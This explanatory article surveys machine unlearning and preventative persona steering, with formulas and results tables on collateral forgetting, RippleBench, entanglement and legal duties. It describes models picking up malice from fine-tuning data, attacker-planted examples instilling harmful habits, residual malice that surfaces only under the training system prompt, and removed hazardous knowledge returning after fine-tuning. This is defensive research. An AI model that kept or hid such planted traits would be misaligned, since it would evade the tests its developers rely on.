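**Influence-based updates** use the earlier formula for removing an example, but apply it to the weights instead of a measured behaviour:

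new weights ≈ θ₀ + (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × (sum of ∇*L*(*z*) over the deleted examples)

As in the one-weight example, this falls short because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Using only the curvature of the remaining examples makes the update exact when the loss is quadratic. For deep networks it is still an approximation. Achille and colleagues explain that many methods therefore add random noise to the weights to hide any information the update failed to remove. A cruder estimate of influence saves computing time but needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

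**Feature editing** changes the model's activations. If *v* is a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept, developers can remove it from the activations *a*:

*a*′ = *a* − (*v*ᵀ*a*)*v*

They can also turn a feature up or down without removing it, which Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) explored as a way to reduce social bias. RMU, the method that disrupted internal activations in the *PrivUn* tests, changes the weights of a few layers instead. It minimises

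average |*a*(unwanted text) − *cu*|² + α × average |*a*(retained text) − *a*₀(retained text)|²

Here *u* is a random direction, *c* is a fixed length and *a*₀ is the original model's activations. The model's processing of unwanted text becomes meaningless, while its processing of retained text should stay the same.

### Preventative steering during fine-tuning

Sometimes developers have to fine-tune on data that they suspect but can't clean. Preventative steering adds the persona vector *v* for an unwanted trait to the activations *h* at one layer throughout fine-tuning:

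steered *h* = *h* + ε*v*

The developers add the malice vector during training and remove it afterwards. This helps prevent malice because the vector already supplies the trait needed to fit the data, so training is less likely to build it into the weights.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on malicious answers pushed the activations towards the "evil" direction without the vector and away from it with the vector. Cancelling the part of the gradient along this direction weakened the protection but did not end it, so something else must contribute too.

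They compared the method with inoculation prompting, which puts a request for the trait in front of the training examples and leaves it out when people use the model. To measure side effects on other learning, they also trained on malicious answers written in capital letters. An ideal defence would block the malice and let the model learn the capitals.

| Result after fine-tuning | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
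|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" score, moderately malicious data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| "Evil" score, very malicious data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Use of capital letters | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

Both defences also blocked about half of the harmless habit of writing in capitals. Stronger settings stopped nearly all the malice, but they stopped the capitals too. The defences differed most in a model that was already malicious. Preventative steering lowered its malice score by 61 points compared with further training on the same data without a defence, while inoculation prompting lowered it by less than one point. Single fixed prompts, which earlier researchers used, worked better than the rotating set of three tested here, but still removed far less of an existing trait than steering did.

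Much of the repaired model's remaining malicious behavior appeared only with the system prompt used in training, so a developer who tests only with a different prompt could miss it.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, favoured the method because it preserves general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourage flattery or invented facts, using vectors of increasing strength against each trait. Scores for general knowledge and coherence barely changed, but refusals changed more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests in one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4% with the vector against invented facts, although the model still scored 77% for inventing facts.

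The fine-tuning data had probably weakened refusals in the first place, so this side effect may be less of a benefit than it seems. The vector against flattery had smaller effects, which varied between safety tests. In Qwen2.5-14B, safety didn't change on one test, improved slightly on a second and worsened on a third, where unsafe answers rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even so, refusals can change while the score for general knowledge stays steady.

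### How shared features spread the damage

Gradient ascent on one example also changes the model's predictions for similar ones. Dolgova and Stich (2026) work out by how much in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. For linear regression, if *x*(*f*) holds the features of the deleted example and *x*(*q*) those of a retained one, then

extra loss on the retained example ≈ *c* × ⟨*x*(*q*), *x*(*f*)⟩²

The extra loss is relative to a retrained model, and *c* is the same for every retained example. If *x*(*f*) has length 1 and each step of ascent increases the model's error on the deleted example by 20%, then after ten steps the error is 6.2 times its original size, an increase of 5.2 times the original error. The prediction for a retained example with an overlap of 0.9 shifts by 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.7 times the original error, and the prediction for one with an overlap of 0.1 shifts by 0.5 times. Because the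 loss squares these shifts, the extra loss is 81 times as large for the example with the higher overlap.

Dolgova and Stich call this damage collateral forgetting if retraining without the deleted data would have avoided it. Retraining also makes a model worse at cases similar to the deleted data, so only the damage beyond that is due to the unlearning method.

They tested several methods on a classifier that sorts small pictures into 100 categories. They deleted half of its training pictures of couches. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

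| Method | All new pictures | New couches | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72.1% | 49.6% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 1,559 |
| Gradient ascent, no retention term | 69.6% | 31.0% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 2 |
| Influence-based update | 71.5% | 32.0% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 30 |
| Local teacher | 70.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% | 53.4% | 227 |

On average, the influence-based update scores only 0.6 points below retraining, but on new pictures of couches it scores 17.6 points below. Couches are one category in a hundred, so this loss barely changes the average. Gradient ascent and the influence-based update also left the model about equally accurate on retained and deleted couch pictures. Both methods damaged its recognition of couches in general and hardly separated the deleted pictures from the others.

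Part of the problem is the choice of target. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from the right answer for a deleted picture, and another common method trains it on random labels. A retrained model would still recognise nearly half of the deleted couches from the ones that remain. Dolgova and Stich therefore train a small "local teacher" on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones and use its predictions as targets:

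loss on retained pictures + β × loss on deleted pictures, with the teacher's predictions as labels

The result depends heavily on which pictures the teacher is trained on. A teacher trained on the nearest pictures recognised 47.9% of the deleted couches, almost the same share as the retrained model, while one trained on random pictures recognised 0.3%. However, the deleted pictures were all alike, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for a mixed set of documents in a language model.

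### RippleBench

For language models, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far the damage spreads from one subject to the next. They started from 584 topics in a test of hazardous biological knowledge and found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each. Claude Sonnet 4 then extracted facts from the articles and turned them into 352,961 different multiple-choice questions. The ripple effect at distance *x* is

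*R*(*x*) = average, over topics at distance *x*, of [original model's accuracy − changed model's accuracy]

They applied this to versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had produced with eight unlearning methods. In all eight, accuracy fell most on subjects near the target and mostly recovered on more distant ones. Accuracy recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains the model to imitate a model ignorant of the subject, but two other methods caused steep losses even on distant subjects. ELM's pattern of accuracy loss was nearly the same in four model families, so a developer may be able to learn a method's typical damage from somebody else's tests.

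The models did much worse on the original hazard questions than on questions about the closest neighbouring topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. This is plausible, but their questions may exaggerate the gap. The correct answer is C for 44% of them, so a model that knew nothing could score 44% by always choosing C, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. A model could have forgotten more about the neighbouring topics than its score suggests.

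### Does entanglement cause the damage?

Two subjects are entangled in a model if they share much of its internal structure. Entangled subjects ought to be harder to separate, but most earlier experiments varied the data or the unlearning method and kept the model the same. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, September 2026) varied the model instead.

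Researchers trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. For a chosen share of the training steps, from 0% to 100%, articles about biology could change only a small reserved part of the network, and the model processed some other articles with that part switched off. Increasing this share made the activations for biology more distinct from those for other subjects. The researchers then used three methods to make each model forget biology and compared the rise in loss on other subjects at the same level of forgetting.

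| Unlearning method | Damage in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones |
|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | About 4 times as much |
| Moving the weights far from their starting point while training on retained data | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping errors |

This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same. However, Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed other properties of the models too. Their results also suggest checking for damage in neighbouring subjects. Medicine and chemistry, which overlap with biology, were damaged more than other subjects, and the retention term didn't protect them because the retained data didn't include them. Developers should add some neighbouring subjects to the retained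 data and keep others for testing.

### How the effect survives or returns

A model can acquire or express the same knowledge in other ways. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures are people's own photographs of him. A user may also supply the missing information in a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never forgotten. Finally, lowering the probability of one sentence raises the probability of others, and Triantafillou and colleagues cite research in which some of those were paraphrases of the sentence the model was supposed to forget.

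When developers switch off one component of a model, others can compensate. In language models, later attention heads sometimes take over part of an earlier head's function, so ablating a single head may change little even if it normally causes the behaviour. Developers can check for this by ablating the suspected components together as well as separately.

Further training can also bring back the original effect, as it did for one method in *PrivUn*. Bogen and colleagues cite a case where training on unrelated, harmless information restored hazardous knowledge. A developer who publishes a model's weights, or lets customers fine-tune it, should therefore repeat the tests after some ordinary fine-tuning.

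Entanglement partly predicts which facts survive unlearning, but the direction depends on the method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored prompts about Harry Potter and about US senators by how densely the people and things they mention are connected in the source texts. Well-connected facts survived better than isolated ones after a method that trains the model to give generic answers. They survived worse after gradient ascent, possibly because they share weights with many other deleted facts, so each step of ascent damages them again. The correlations were weak, at most 0.33 in either direction, so the score can help developers decide which facts to test first but can't replace the tests. The score measures links in the text, while Wybitul and colleagues measured overlap in the model's activations.

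### When developers know only some of the bad examples

Corrective unlearning tries to remove the effect of bad data when developers have found only part of it. Untraining is the wrong aim here, even if it works perfectly. Suppose an attacker's examples give a harmful habit a total support of *s* = 4 in the earlier formula, 1 − e^(−*s*). The model then shows the habit 98% of the time. If developers find half of the examples and completely remove their influence, the rate falls only to 86%. If they do the same with 90% of the examples, it falls to 33%.

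Research reviewed by Triantafillou and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. Methods designed for cases where all the bad data is known failed badly when only part of it had been identified. A corrective method has to generalise from the known bad examples to the unknown ones. This should be easier if the bad examples share a feature, such as an odd phrase, than if someone mislabelled records at random. But good examples may share that feature, and then the repair also harms the model's performance on them.

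*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) reports conflicting evidence on whether a partial repair is worth making. In some studies, forgetting only some of the mislabelled examples improved accuracy, while others suggest that it may backfire. I would therefore leave some of the known bad examples out of the repair and measure whether it removes their effect too. If it doesn't, it probably isn't removing the effect of undiscovered bad examples either.

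### What law and policy can expect

Bogen and colleagues argue that lawmakers and researchers often expect unlearning to do things that it can't. A model may still produce something similar after the data is removed from training, and blocking an output leaves the data in place. Neither method can control what people do with an answer that is harmless in itself. A developer who uses a filter may even have to keep the information that someone asked to have deleted, because a system that blocks a man's home address needs some way to recognise it.

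Marino's team replies that many legal duties don't require perfect removal. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy in high-risk systems and remaining risks that are "acceptable", so a method that removes enough mislabelled data could help even without a guarantee. The team lists six possible uses under the Act, including reducing bias and countering planted data, but finds technical or legal gaps in them. It also reads Article 10 as a rule about datasets, so changing the model afterwards would not fix a breach.

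The two positions are closer than they first appear. Bogen and colleagues accept that reasonable efforts may satisfy some laws, and recommend judging each method against the particular law. Marino and colleagues don't count output filters as unlearning at all, which removes part of the dispute. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much the methods will improve, and for now the studies of collateral forgetting support the sceptics more. Distinguishing untraining from unlearning would also clarify the legal question. A request to erase one person's records calls for untraining, while a duty to reduce dangerous advice calls for unlearning or output controls.

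### Choosing a method and its checks

Developers should consider the required assurance first, because it rules out most of the options. The table matches that assurance to their access and to the share of the bad data they have identified.

| Access | Bad data identified | Assurance needed | Method | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, an earlier checkpoint and enough computing power | All | Certainty that the examples have no influence | Retrain | New leaks and lost abilities among similar examples |
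| Training data and weights | All | Statistical evidence | Influence-based update with noise, or a local teacher for a small classifier | Comparison with a few retrained models, especially on the nearest neighbours |
| Weights and some ordinary data | Some, or only examples of the behaviour | A lower rate of harm | Gradient ascent with retention, RMU or feature editing | Hidden bad examples, neighbouring subjects, paraphrases, and a repeat after ordinary fine-tuning |
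| Weights, before fine-tuning on suspect data | Little or none | A lower chance of acquiring a known trait | Preventative steering | Several safety tests, the skills that the data should teach, and the system prompt used in training |
| Prompts and answers only | Any | A quick reduction | Instruction or output filter | Harmful answers that get through and harmless ones that don't |

Developers who expect many deletion requests can prepare by training separate submodels on separate parts of the data and combining their answers. To remove a record, they can then delete or retrain only the submodel that learned from it. Achille and colleagues warn that splitting the data into smaller parts makes deletion faster but can make the combined model slower and less accurate.

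If developers need certainty but have found only some of the bad examples, no method in the table is enough. They have to keep searching for the rest, or drop the whole source and retrain. An instruction or filter can limit the harm in the meantime, but it doesn't repair the model.
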